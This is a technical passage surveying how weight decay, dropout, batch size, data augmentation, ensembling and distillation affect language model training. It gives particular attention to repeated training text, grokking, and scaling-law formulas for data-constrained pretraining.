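D'Angelo and colleagues then trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on web text. The gap was close to zero even without weight decay, but runs with a decay of 0.1 or 0.3 ended with a lower training loss than the run without it. DeepMind's Chinchilla team had seen the same effect in 2022, when weight decay lowered the loss by about 0.02, mainly towards the end of training. In ridge regression a penalty can only worsen the fit to the training data, so here weight decay must have been helping the optimiser.

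The proposed explanation is that weight decay limits the length of the weight vector, so each training step has more effect. Optimisers such as Adam move every weight by roughly the same small amount, the learning rate, whatever the size of the slope. If multiplying all the weights by a constant hardly changes the predictions, which is only approximately true of language models, then the predictions depend mainly on the vector's direction. A step of fixed length turns a long vector less than a short one. Weights tend to grow during training, so without decay each step has less and less effect. D'Angelo and colleagues therefore define an effective learning rate as the learning rate divided by the length of the weight vector. Weight decay keeps this rate higher.

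To test this, they trained a network without weight decay and adjusted its learning rate so that the effective rate matched that of a run with decay. The two loss curves coincided throughout training.

A higher rate has a cost as well as a benefit. For least squares, the excess loss after t steps is at most about

(1 − ημ)ᵗ × D + η × noise,

where η is the learning rate, μ the smallest curvature of the loss, and D the squared distance from the starting weights to the best ones. With ημ = 0.001, 5,000 steps reduce the first term to 0.7% of D, while half that learning rate leaves 8%. The second term is twice as large at the higher rate. This explains why runs with decay can look worse for much of training and pull ahead only near the end, when the schedule lowers the learning rate and the noise fades. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) shows a similar pattern in another language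 model. The runs with and without decay had about the same validation loss for 60,000 steps, after which the run with decay did better.

In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models in a single pass over 96 billion tokens. Some were autoregressive models, which predict the next token, and others were diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a passage. Neither kind benefited from weight decay, and both converged faster without it. But when an autoregressive model saw the same billion tokens 96 times, removing weight decay did severe damage.

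The single-pass result is compatible with the optimisation account. If weight decay acts like a change of learning rate, it should have little effect where changing the learning rate has little effect, and Ni and colleagues found that three different peak learning rates led to nearly the same final performance. The length of training probably matters too. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, varied the decay in models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the validation loss was lowest at a decay between 0.5 and 1.0, depending on the model. With 140 tokens per parameter, the usual default of 0.1 did better than 0.3 and 1.0. The single-pass models that gained nothing from weight decay had 96 tokens per parameter.

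Han and colleagues also found that weight decay narrows what gap there is. In 1-billion-parameter models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the gap at the end of training shrank steadily as the decay rose. But the validation loss was lowest at a decay of 0.6, so raising the decay to 1.0 narrowed the gap while making the model worse. The training loss must have risen by more than the gap fell.

Decay had one benefit that did not show up in validation loss. With 140 tokens per parameter, the loss was 2.609 at a decay of 0.1, 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0, but the models trained with the two higher decays did noticeably better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Han and colleagues suggest that decay leads to tidier internal representations, since simple linear classifiers could use them to identify a text's topic or sentiment more accurately.

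### Weight decay and stable training

Weight decay also prevents some training runs from failing. Developers usually train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that stores so few digits that its values between 128 and 256 are all whole numbers. Ni and colleagues note that weights grow larger without decay, and that a model's raw scores for the next token can become too large for the format to represent precisely. Scores of 129.8 and 130.2 both round to 130, so a token that should be about 1.5 times as likely as another becomes equally likely. In one GPT-2 set-up, all three of D'Angelo's runs without decay diverged in bfloat16, while 32-bit training stayed stable. Lowering the learning rate also prevented divergence but slowed training, and a high learning rate with weight decay gave the best final loss.

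Training can also become unstable when the loss curves too sharply. Along a direction where the loss is Sw²/2, the curvature is S, and a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηS. If S exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. In many networks the largest curvature rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, then stays near it. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* that weight decay slows this rise. In convolutional networks it also damped the oscillations around the limit. In fully connected networks, the curvature settled well below the limit when decay was strong enough, at about 80 instead of 100 when the decay and the learning rate were both 0.02.

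Even then, individual steps often raised the loss, so low curvature did not mean that training had become stable. Saether and colleagues used small networks, 5,000 images and gradient descent on the whole dataset at once, and their results may not carry over to language models.

### How it narrows the gap over many passes

Weight decay lowers the test error of networks that see their data many times, though usually not by much. In Zhang's CIFAR-10 experiments it added at most 1.6 points of accuracy. It also seems to work differently from the ridge penalty. D'Angelo and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10 and found runs that ended with the same training loss and weight size but different test errors, depending on the learning rate used earlier, so weight size cannot explain the difference. On Tiny-ImageNet, another image dataset, the best results came wherever the learning rate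 times the decay was about 0.005.

They propose that weight decay combined with a large learning rate stops the training loss from falling to zero, which keeps the updates noisy. The noise steers training towards functions whose outputs change little when the weights change slightly. This conjecture has experimental support, and they conclude from it that weight decay is never useful as an explicit penalty. Even if they are right about the mechanism, weight decay still narrows the gap in this setting.

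### Dropout in a single pass

Dropout has largely disappeared from the pretraining of large language models. Its inventors switched off half the units in 2012, the developers of BERT and GPT-2 switched off 10%, and the developers of LLaMA reported no dropout. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) had already proposed setting dropout to zero in the first epoch and raising it in later epochs.

In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested whether language models pretrained for a single epoch do better without dropout. They trained BERT models, which fill in masked words, and Pythia models of 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which predict the next token. Both had a lower loss on held-out text without dropout. The Pythia models were also better at telling grammatical sentences from near-identical ungrammatical ones, and BERT answered reading-comprehension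 questions better after fine-tuning. On the 1.4-billion-parameter model, a dropout rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3 but still slowed learning.

Other researchers had suggested using dropout only early in training, to reduce underfitting. Liu and colleagues tried using it for the first 35% of training, and this also produced worse models than no dropout.

Dropout makes learning slower and noisier. This can be worthwhile over several passes through the data, because dropout narrows the gap, but in a single pass there is almost no gap to narrow. Liu and colleagues therefore kept dropout on for fine-tuning, which took two or three epochs. Their largest model is small by current standards, but larger models trained on proportionally more text should not need dropout in a single pass any more than theirs did.

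### Grokking

In some small networks, a large gap persists for a long time and then suddenly closes. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks on arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number. If that number is 97, then 90 + 20 gives 13. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible sums, and the network trains repeatedly on some of them. It soon gets every training sum right but does badly on the rest, which are used for testing. Much later, its test accuracy jumps to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues called this grokking.

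Weight decay is one proposed explanation for why some networks generalise long after they have memorised their training data. A network can memorise sums quickly, but only with large weights, while the general rule needs smaller weights and takes longer to find. Once the network has memorised the training sums, the two solutions have almost the same training loss, and weight decay gradually moves the network towards the one with smaller weights. Each step shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength, so the delay between memorising and generalising should be proportional to 1/(ηλ). Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives this scaling for linear models and finds it in networks that learn modular addition. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tests the same idea with ten runs at each of eight decay strengths.

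| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average steps until they did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – |

The networks that failed at low decay may only have needed more time. If the delay is proportional to 1/λ, the jump should come after more than 100,000 steps at λ = 0.01 and more than a million at λ = 0.001. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), which also varied depth, architecture and activation function, concludes that weight decay is the main factor in whether and when grokking occurs.

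Other experiments show that networks can generalise on these tasks without weight decay. In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Hwang and Park (2026) trained a two-layer network on modular addition this way, and it reached perfect test accuracy. They used 80% of the sums for training, which makes the task fairly easy because the network has already seen y + x for most unseen sums x + y. They argue that learning such symmetries makes networks generalise. Adding a training term that encourages consistent answers across symmetric sums made the network generalise up to 100 times sooner.

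In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) prove that grokking can occur without weight decay in a model simple enough to solve. Each input has one weak feature, of size ε, that always matches the label, and d nuisance features that are noise. The model fits most of the n training labels almost immediately using the nuisance features. Its weight on the weak feature is a product of two parameters that start small, so it grows slowly, over a time proportional to 1/(ε(1 − d/n)).

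With 400 examples, 360 nuisance features and ε = 0.01, the nuisance features alone can explain about 90% of the variation in the training labels. That is enough to classify nearly all the training examples correctly, but some loss remains, so training keeps increasing the weight on the informative feature. As that weight grows, the nuisance weights have less left to fit, so they shrink even without weight decay, and test accuracy rises. If there are more nuisance features than examples, however, the model can reach zero training loss without the informative feature, and it stops learning that feature.

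Too much decay prevents the jump. In the same example, reaching 95% test accuracy requires the informative feature to supply about 83% of the label, and any decay above roughly 0.00017 keeps it below that level permanently. When Gning and Dohmatob set the decay to 0.001, the network never reached 95%.

Weight decay is therefore not necessary for grokking, though a moderate amount can make it happen much sooner. The studies that call it the main control are probably right about the networks they trained. These results don't apply directly to single-pass pretraining, because grokking happens when a network trains on the same few thousand examples many times.

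### Telling the two effects apart

The true error is the training error plus the gap, so an experimenter can train the same network with and without a regulariser and see which part changed.

| Training error | Error on new data | Gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower by the same amount | Unchanged | Weight decay on GPT-2, one pass |
| Zero either way | Lower | Narrower | Weight decay on image networks, many passes |
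| Higher | Higher by less | Narrower | Decay raised from 0.6 to 1.0 in a 1-billion-parameter model |
| Higher | Higher by the same amount | Unchanged | Dropout, one pass |

The first and last rows show effects on optimisation, and the middle two show effects on the gap. The last row is partly an inference, because Liu and colleagues reported only the held-out loss. Because the gap was near zero, the training loss must have risen by about as much as the held-out loss.

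The training error has to come from running the finished model on examples it trained on, with dropout switched off and any penalty left out. The loss logged during a single pass is unsuitable because each batch was new to the model when its loss was recorded. Comparing that loss with the validation loss shows no gap, even if the model has since memorised the batch. Over repeated passes, the logged loss does reveal overfitting. In the experiments of *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), which repeated the same text many times, the training loss fell towards zero while the validation loss rose.

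If a regulariser lowers training and test error equally, the experimenter can try to get the same gain without it by changing the learning rate, as D'Angelo and colleagues did. If that works, the regulariser was acting as an optimisation setting.

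## Which remedy gains most when training text is limited

A single pass over fresh text leaves almost no generalisation gap, but developers can keep to one pass only while they have enough text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that the web text available for training grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power spent on pretraining grows fourfold. Developers whose computing power outgrows their supply of text have to repeat the text, and the gap returns. They can spend the extra computing power on a larger model, on more passes with a stronger penalty, or on several models whose predictions they average. Kim and colleagues tried all of these on the same 200 million tokens, so the losses are directly comparable.

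### How much a repeated token is worth

In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla team fitted a formula to the validation loss of language models with N parameters trained on D tokens:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added when the model is too small, and the third is the loss added when there is too little text. The formula assumes that every token is new.

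Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues adapted it in 2023 by counting repeated text at a discount. As Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain, U unique tokens that the model reads R extra times count as

effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))),

where R* is a constant fitted to experiments. If R* were 15, four passes would count as 3.7 passes over new text and 16 passes as 10.5. No number of passes could ever count as more than 16.

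Under this formula, extra passes over the training text can stop helping but never make a model worse. Real models do get worse after too many passes, and Kim and colleagues point out that Muennighoff's group removed most of the overfitted runs before fitting the formula.

### Three remedies on the same 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters and measured the loss on held-out text from the same source. For their "standard recipe", they tuned the learning rate and number of epochs separately for each size. The best loss was 3.75 nats per token. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million one, and a tenfold increase in size never lowered the loss by as much as 0.1 nats.

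They then tuned weight decay as well, searching until no change to a single setting improved the result. The usual value is 0.1.

| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best epochs | Best epochs, standard recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 | 8 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 | 8 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 | 4 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 | 4 |

The best decay was up to 32 times the usual value, and it doubled the useful number of epochs at every size. Larger models now did better than smaller ones throughout, just as the best ridge penalty removes the peak of double descent in least squares. With N in billions, the losses followed

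loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

so doubling the parameters roughly halves the distance to 3.43. The formula gives about 3.47 for the 1.4-billion model, which has seven parameters for every training token. The Chinchilla rule of thumb is 20 tokens for every parameter.

Each ensemble averaged the raw next-token scores of 300-million-parameter models trained from different random starts, with the text in a different order for each. One such model has a loss of 3.57. Adding members lowered the loss towards 3.34, and the remaining distance shrank roughly in proportion to one over the number of members, as in the variance formula for averages. By that rule, two members reach about 3.46, which is better than the 3.51 or so expected from a single 600-million-parameter model. Three members reach about 3.42, which is below the limit of 3.43 for a single model of any size.

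A large ensemble did better when its members were trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than was best for a single model. This lowered the ensemble's limit from 3.34 to 3.27, although each member overfit more on its own. Breiman left his trees unpruned for the same reason.

Finally, Kim and colleagues let both the number of members and their size grow, which gave a limit of 3.17.

| Recipe | Loss | Measured or extrapolated |
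|---|---|---|
| Standard, best size | 3.75 | Measured |
| One 300-million model, tuned decay | 3.57 | Measured |
| Tuned decay, ever larger model | 3.43 | Extrapolated |
| Ever more 300-million models | 3.34 | Extrapolated |
| Same, members tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 | Extrapolated |
| Eight 300-million models | 3.32 | Measured |
| Ever more and ever larger models | 3.17 | Extrapolated |

The extrapolated figures deserve some caution. The curve behind 3.43 has three free constants and was fitted to four model sizes, so a wrong shape would be hard to detect. The figure of 3.17 relies on two extrapolations, first over member counts and then over model sizes. Repeating the fit for single models with three random seeds moved the limit by at most 0.02, but this checks only the effect of noise, not whether the curve has the right shape.

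### What a lower loss is worth in text

Kim and colleagues also asked how much more text the standard recipe would need to match each loss. They repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve of the form A/D^α + E for each recipe. The exponents were all between 0.23 and 0.24, and the floors E between 1.89 and 1.96. If two recipes share the same floor and exponent, then

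data multiple = (standard loss − E)^(1/α) / (new loss − E)^(1/α).

With E = 1.93 and α = 0.235, a loss of 3.43 corresponds to training on 2.3 times as much text, and a loss of 3.17 to 5.1 times as much. The paper's estimates are 2.29 and 5.17. Because α is small, a modest drop in loss corresponds to a large increase in text. These multiples would be the same for any amount of text if the loss floors were equal, but the fitted floors are only close.

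The multiples that don't depend on extrapolating to a limit are smaller. With tuned weight decay, the best single 1.4-billion-parameter model was equivalent to having 2.09 times as much text. Averaging five such models raised this to 3.75 times, a further factor of 1.8. Weight decay gained more and adds no computation when the model is in use, while the ensemble needs five times as much computation as a single model for every prediction.

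The gains also appeared on tests of knowledge and common sense, which Kim and colleagues ran only after they had chosen their recipes. The best ensemble beat the best standard model by about 9% on average. In a separate test on mathematical text, an ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens did better than ordinary training on the full 73 billion.

### Moving an ensemble's gain into one model

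Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another model or an ensemble, the teacher. Running the student takes less compute than running an ensemble. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text without a prompt, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens.

The ensemble's loss was 3.32 and the student's was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of the student's size trained only on the original text. The student kept 83% of the ensemble's gain at an eighth of its size. It did as well as an ensemble of four, and better than the extrapolated limit for single models of any size. Training the student takes more computation because the eight teachers have to be trained first.

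Distillation also worked with a single teacher of 300 million parameters, and a student of the same size reached a loss of about 3.43. This is surprising because the teacher's text contains nothing that was not in the original data, and other researchers have found that models trained on their own output get worse. Mixing in the real text seems to prevent that. One proposed explanation is that the student starts from its own random weights and learns some features that the teacher missed, so it acts somewhat like an ensemble of two models.

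### A formula in which repetition can hurt

Lovelace and colleagues wanted a formula that would also describe overfitted runs. They trained hundreds of models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to the runs with a single epoch, used it to predict the other runs as if repeated tokens were new, and looked at how far the real losses exceeded the predictions. The excess grew with each extra epoch, and it grew faster for larger models and smaller amounts of text. The simplest version of their formula keeps the Chinchilla terms, counts every repeated token in full, and adds one more term:

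penalty = P × R × N/U,

where R is the number of epochs after the first, N/U is the number of parameters per unique token, and P is a fitted constant. On 100 million tokens, four epochs cost a 100-million model 3P and a 300-million model 9P. A version with four constants fits better, and in it the penalty grows faster than in proportion to R.

Every extra epoch adds the same penalty in the simple version, but it reduces the cost of too little text by less than the epoch before. Each model therefore has a best number of epochs. Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives

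(best number of epochs)^(1 + β) = βB × U^(1 − β)/(PN).

If β is 0.24, close to Kim and colleagues' exponents, doubling the model's size reduces the best number of epochs by 43%.

Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty constant by roughly 70%. If nothing else changed, this would raise the best number of epochs by a factor of 2.6, broadly in line with the doubling that Kim and colleagues found. The fitted formula implies that the usual value works better on small computing budgets and the stronger one only on larger budgets.

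The formula also helps decide how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between model size and epochs. Training takes about 6 × N × (tokens processed) arithmetic operations, so with fixed text and computing power, the product of N and the number of epochs is fixed too. Using a larger model for fewer epochs reduces the loss caused by the model being too small. It also slightly reduces the penalty, because the first epoch adds no penalty and makes up a larger share of the training. Only the text term gets worse, because the model processes fewer tokens in total.

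To test this, Lovelace and colleagues trained the model that each formula predicted to be best. One comparison used 250 million unique tokens and 5 × 10¹⁸ operations. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Formula used | Parameters | Epochs | R × N/U | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 280 million | 12 | 12.3 | 25.31 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 500 million | 7 | 12.0 | 23.91 |
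| Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million | 5 | 11.2 | 22.90 |

The largest model had a lower loss than the smallest, 3.13 compared with 3.23, even though it processed 1.25 billion tokens and the smallest processed 3 billion. The penalty factor is nearly the same in all three rows, so in the simple version of the formula most of the gain comes from the extra parameters.

With 500 million unique tokens, doubling the computing budget made the Chinchilla choice worse, raising its perplexity from 18.95 to 20.44, and Muennighoff's choice got worse too. The choice from the new formula improved from 18.48 to 17.73. This last choice was a model of 2.2 billion parameters trained for three epochs, more than twice the size of any model used to fit the formula, which makes this a fairly severe test.

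Muennighoff's group recommended smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues disagree, and attribute the difference to a choice of method in the earlier analysis. Their formula also fits the published runs from Muennighoff's group better than that group's own formula does.

### Batch size and the order of the text

Sewon Min's *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (October 2026) tests settings that other studies of repeated text had mostly not examined, including the batch size, the number of text sequences the model processes before each update. A small batch gives a noisier estimate of the slope of the loss. This noise is usually a nuisance when the model sees the text only once, but it seems to act as a regulariser when the text repeats.

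Min trained three sizes of model on one billion tokens, and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs for each batch size. The best batch was close to 64 sequences, while public recipes for models of similar scale use 512 to 2,048. Reducing the batch from 512 to 64 lowered the loss of the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 3.124 to 2.977. The same change lowered the loss of the 474-million-parameter model by 0.04 and that of the 153-million-parameter model by 0.08. The largest model eventually had a lower training loss with a batch of 512 than with 64 but a higher validation loss, so its generalisation gap was larger. A batch of 16 also led to overfitting, probably because it allows so many more updates per epoch.

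The order of the text also matters. Kim and colleagues kept the text in the same order in every epoch. Min compared this with two methods that change the sequences each epoch: shuffling them, or cutting the documents into new ones. The table shows the lowest validation loss of the 1.5-billion model under each method.

| Presentation of the text | Batch of 64 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Same order every epoch | 3.011 | 3.205 |
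| Sequences shuffled every epoch | 2.977 | 3.124 |
| Documents cut into new sequences every epoch | 2.971 | 3.064 |
| Same, with shared and decayed embeddings | 2.946 | 3.030 |

Embeddings are the tables that translate tokens into the model's internal numbers and back. The model in the last row uses one table for both directions, and weight decay applies to it.

These results complicate the case for very strong weight decay. With a batch of 64, a decay of 0.3 was best from the first epoch until the loss stopped improving. Decay mattered much more with large batches or less text. Kim and colleagues had a fifth as much text, so their larger values may be right for their setting, but part of the benefit may have come from correcting for a fixed order.

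Training with small batches is slow because the updates have to happen one after another. Min estimates that training a 70-billion-parameter model this way on 10 trillion tokens could take more than 20 years. A deadline therefore makes larger batches necessary, and other regularisers then matter more.

### Altering the text

Researchers have long trained image models on altered copies of the data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to repeated text in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a model with 150 million parameters on only 75 million tokens. Without alterations, its validation loss fell to a minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16, then rose until the run ended at epoch 100.

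| Alteration during training | Lowest loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Replace 15% of input tokens with random ones | 3.841 | 28 |
| Replace 15% of input tokens with a blank | 3.910 | 28 |
| Predict half of the sequences backwards | 3.910 | 32 |
| Sometimes predict a token up to five places ahead | 3.870 | 60 |
| Move a middle portion to the end and predict it there | 3.947 | 16 |

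Combining a low rate of random replacement with backwards and further-ahead prediction lowered the loss to 3.805. The alterations that helped most left the task close to ordinary next-token prediction. When the model had to predict each of the next five tokens equally often, instead of mostly the next one, its lowest loss was 4.016, no better than without any alteration. Moving the middle of a sequence to the end helped a little at first, but by epoch 40 the loss was higher than without it.

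However, the baseline was weak because it used a weight decay of 0.033, while Kim and colleagues found 0.8 best for a model of this size with nearly three times as much text. A tuned baseline would probably have overfitted later, and these runs don't show how much of the 0.21 gain would remain.

### The Slowrun contest

The research group Q Labs runs a public contest on the same problem, *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), in which entrants train models on 100 million tokens of web text and the lowest validation loss wins. Some tracks limit computing time, and one has almost no limit. Entrants can change anything, including the model's architecture, so the record shows which remedies people keep when they can combine them freely.

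The first entry, in February 2026, was a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer that reached a loss of 3.402 with a weight decay of 1.6 and dropout of 0.1. Without strong regularisation, a 1.4-billion-parameter model had beaten a 2.7-billion-parameter one, but heavy weight decay reversed the order, as in the experiments of Kim and colleagues. Dropout improved the result further, although it makes models worse when pretraining makes only one pass over the data.

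The next day, averaging eight such models brought the loss in the unlimited track to 3.264. Later entries trained the models in sequence, with each learning to imitate the previous one as well as to predict the text. This lowered the loss from 3.166 to 3.126. As of early May 2026, the unlimited record on the leaderboard was 3.001, set on 23 April.

The track limited to one hour on a single server improved from 3.402 to 3.195 in two months, a gain of 0.207, compared with 0.138 for going from one model to eight. Most of the improvements changed the architecture or the training schedule, and some averaged the weights of a single model over the course of training, which adds no computation at prediction time.

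*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reported a lower loss of 2.987 in June, using the contest's text and a total of 960 epochs. The method collects many models from a few training runs. The learning rate repeatedly falls over two epochs and then jumps back up, and the program saves a snapshot of the model at each low point. After the first few snapshots, the model also learns to imitate the latest one. The final prediction is a weighted average of the snapshots' predictions, with weights fitted on text that none of them trained on.

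For comparison, eight independent 1.8-billion-parameter models trained for 32 epochs each (256 in total) reached 3.048. Two runs with snapshots reached 3.003 in the same 256 total epochs, and a single run with snapshots matched the eight independent models after only about 56. Some of the difference comes from averaging up to 128 snapshots instead of eight models, but with eight snapshots the method still needed only about 67 epochs to match them. Returns then diminish quickly, and going from 256 to 960 epochs gained just 0.016.

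The same approach helps outside language. *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) applied it to molecules, DNA and crystal structures written as sequences of symbols. In one run on molecules, the tuned baseline had a loss of 0.6095, the single snapshots levelled off near 0.600, and the average of 64 snapshots reached 0.5935. Averaging accounted for about two fifths of the improvement over the baseline. The rest came from changes to the individual model, such as applying the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters that could memorise data.

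### Where the advice conflicts

Losses from different studies can't be compared because the text and tokens differ, but the advice can. All these studies found that models overfit repeated text under ordinary settings, and that stronger regularisation of some kind makes more epochs useful. Kim's group and Q Labs also found that stronger regularisation makes larger models worthwhile again. Wherever researchers averaged models, the loss fell further.

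The best number of epochs varies enormously.

| Study | Unique tokens | Parameters | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelace and colleagues | 250 million | 700 million | 5 |
| Kim and colleagues | 200 million | 1.4 billion | 8 |
| Kim and colleagues | 200 million | 300 million | 16 |
| Min | 1 billion | 1.5 billion | 32 |
| Min | 1 billion | 153 million | 240 |
| Mandal and colleagues | 100 million | 1.8 billion | 128 per run |

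Much of this difference comes from the conditions of each study. Lovelace and colleagues fixed the computing power, so training for more epochs meant using a smaller model. The others looked for the lowest loss regardless of computing power. Mandal and colleagues could train for far longer because they averaged snapshots of the model along the way.

Within each study, larger models reach their best loss sooner, as the penalty formula implies. Before improving the presentation of the text, Min found the best loss at epoch 112 for the 153-million-parameter model. Scaling that by the formula gives about 45 epochs for the 474-million model and 18 for the 1.5-billion one. The actual figures were 32 and 20, so the formula gets the direction of the effect right and its size roughly right.

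The disagreement about model size is more real. Kim and colleagues prefer two 300-million-parameter models to one of 600 million, while Lovelace and colleagues would put additional computing power into a larger model, but did not test ensembles. Kim and colleagues' comparison keeps the total number of parameters equal, and so the computation needed for each prediction, but not the computation needed for training. At the best settings for single models, the two small models train for 16 epochs each and the large one for eight, so the pair needs twice as much computing power to train. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the pair is better when computing power for training is fixed.

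Mandal and colleagues compared ensembles with equal training budgets. Eight independent models trained for 32 epochs each beat sixteen trained for 16, so adding models but training each for fewer epochs can make an ensemble worse. With snapshots, a single run was best up to about 128 total epochs, and two runs were better beyond that.

Min leaves out ensembles because every member must run for each prediction. Distilling an ensemble into a single student model removes most of that objection, but Kim and colleagues measured the gain against single models that read the text in the same order every epoch. Changing the batch size, the order and the embeddings lowered the loss of Min's 1.5-billion-parameter model by 0.26 compared with a fixed order and a batch of 512, while the student's loss was 0.21 lower than an ordinary model's. The two figures come from models trained on different amounts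 of text, and no one has yet compared a student with a single model that already has Min's improvements.

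## Whether an ensemble does more than one larger model

Kim and colleagues estimated that, on 200 million tokens of text, averaging ever more models of one size would lower the loss to 3.34, while making a single model ever larger would lower it only to 3.43. By that estimate, averaging can reduce the loss further than adding parameters can. Studies of image networks and of simplified models suggest instead that an ensemble is an indirect way of getting the predictions of a larger network.

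### The sceptical evidence from image networks

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks, a standard image design, with one much wider network, WideResNet-18-4. Both had a Brier score (the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer) of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a second set of images that other researchers had collected by the same procedure.

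An ensemble and a single larger network can have the same average score but do well on different images. To check for this, Abe and colleagues measured how much each one improved on a single ResNet-18 for every image. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about what they would expect from two ensembles of equal accuracy. For the Brier score, the gain from averaging equals the variance among the ensemble's members, so the disagreement between small networks roughly predicts where a larger network would do better.

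Abe and colleagues also found that ensemble members disagree more on unfamiliar images, a pattern often used to argue that ensembles give a better warning there. But when they compared only images on which the individual networks were equally unsure, members disagreed almost as much on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones. They then plotted error on unfamiliar images against error on familiar ones for 137 single networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet. Ensembles followed the same trend as the single networks, so an ensemble did no better on unfamiliar images than a single network with equal accuracy on familiar ones.

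These comparisons hold accuracy fixed and do not measure which method needs less compute. Abe and colleagues say that the choice may depend on the compute available for training and prediction, and that training one network to match an ensemble is not always easy.

### Why wide models with fixed features behave like ensembles

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, explain the result with random-feature models. Such a model is a network with one hidden layer whose first layer keeps its random starting values, so training sets only the output weights. Its prediction is

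h(x) = (1/√D) × Σ θᵢ φ(ωᵢ, x),

where φ(ωᵢ, x) is the value of random feature i at the input x, θᵢ is its trained weight, and D is the number of features. Suppose D is larger than the number of training examples N, and training finds the minimum-norm exact fit.

Let k(x, x′) be the average of φ(ω, x) φ(ω, x′) over random features, which measures how similar the model finds two inputs. Let K hold these values for every pair of training inputs, k(x) the values between x and each training input, and y the training labels. As D grows without limit, the prediction approaches k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y. The theorem states that for every D above N,

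average of h(x) over random draws of the features = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y.

The left side is the prediction of an infinite ensemble, and the right side is that of one infinitely wide model. Ensembles with members of any width above N would therefore average to the same function.

The theorem assumes that all members train on the same data and that each draws its features independently from one distribution. K must be invertible, products of feature values must not have heavy tails, and the features must always allow an exact fit. Earlier proofs assumed normally distributed features, but Dern and colleagues drop that assumption.

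The equality is only approximate under these weaker conditions. Suppose there is one training example, with label 1, and each feature is equally likely to be 1 or 2 there and is always 1 at the test input. The minimum-norm prediction is the sum of the feature values divided by the sum of their squares. An infinitely wide model predicts 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. A model with two features predicts 1 if both values are 1, 0.6 if they differ, and 0.5 if both are 2, which averages 0.675. The discrepancy shrinks in proportion to 1/D and is about 0.0005 at D = 200 features, so the theorem is a very good approximation in this example. The equality is exact for normally distributed features.

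Real budgets are finite, so the practical comparison is between M models with D features each and one model with M × D features. Both have nearly the same average prediction, and only the scatter around it differs. For normally distributed features, the variance of one model over the random draws is proportional to 1/(D − N − 1). The variances are then in proportion to

1/(M(D − N − 1)) for the ensemble and 1/(MD − N − 1) for the single model.

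With 100 examples and four members, the ensemble's variance is 9.4 times the single model's at 110 features per member, 1.8 times at 200 and 1.04 times at 2,000. The single model is much better close to the point of exact fit, but the two are nearly interchangeable far beyond it.

Dern and colleagues also prove that, under a small ridge penalty λ, the infinite ensemble and the infinitely wide model differ by at most a constant times λ. Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, consider penalties of any strength. They prove that dividing a fixed total number of random features among more members always raises the error when each arrangement uses its best penalty. Enlarging a single model can hold the bias constant while reducing the variance faster than adding members would.

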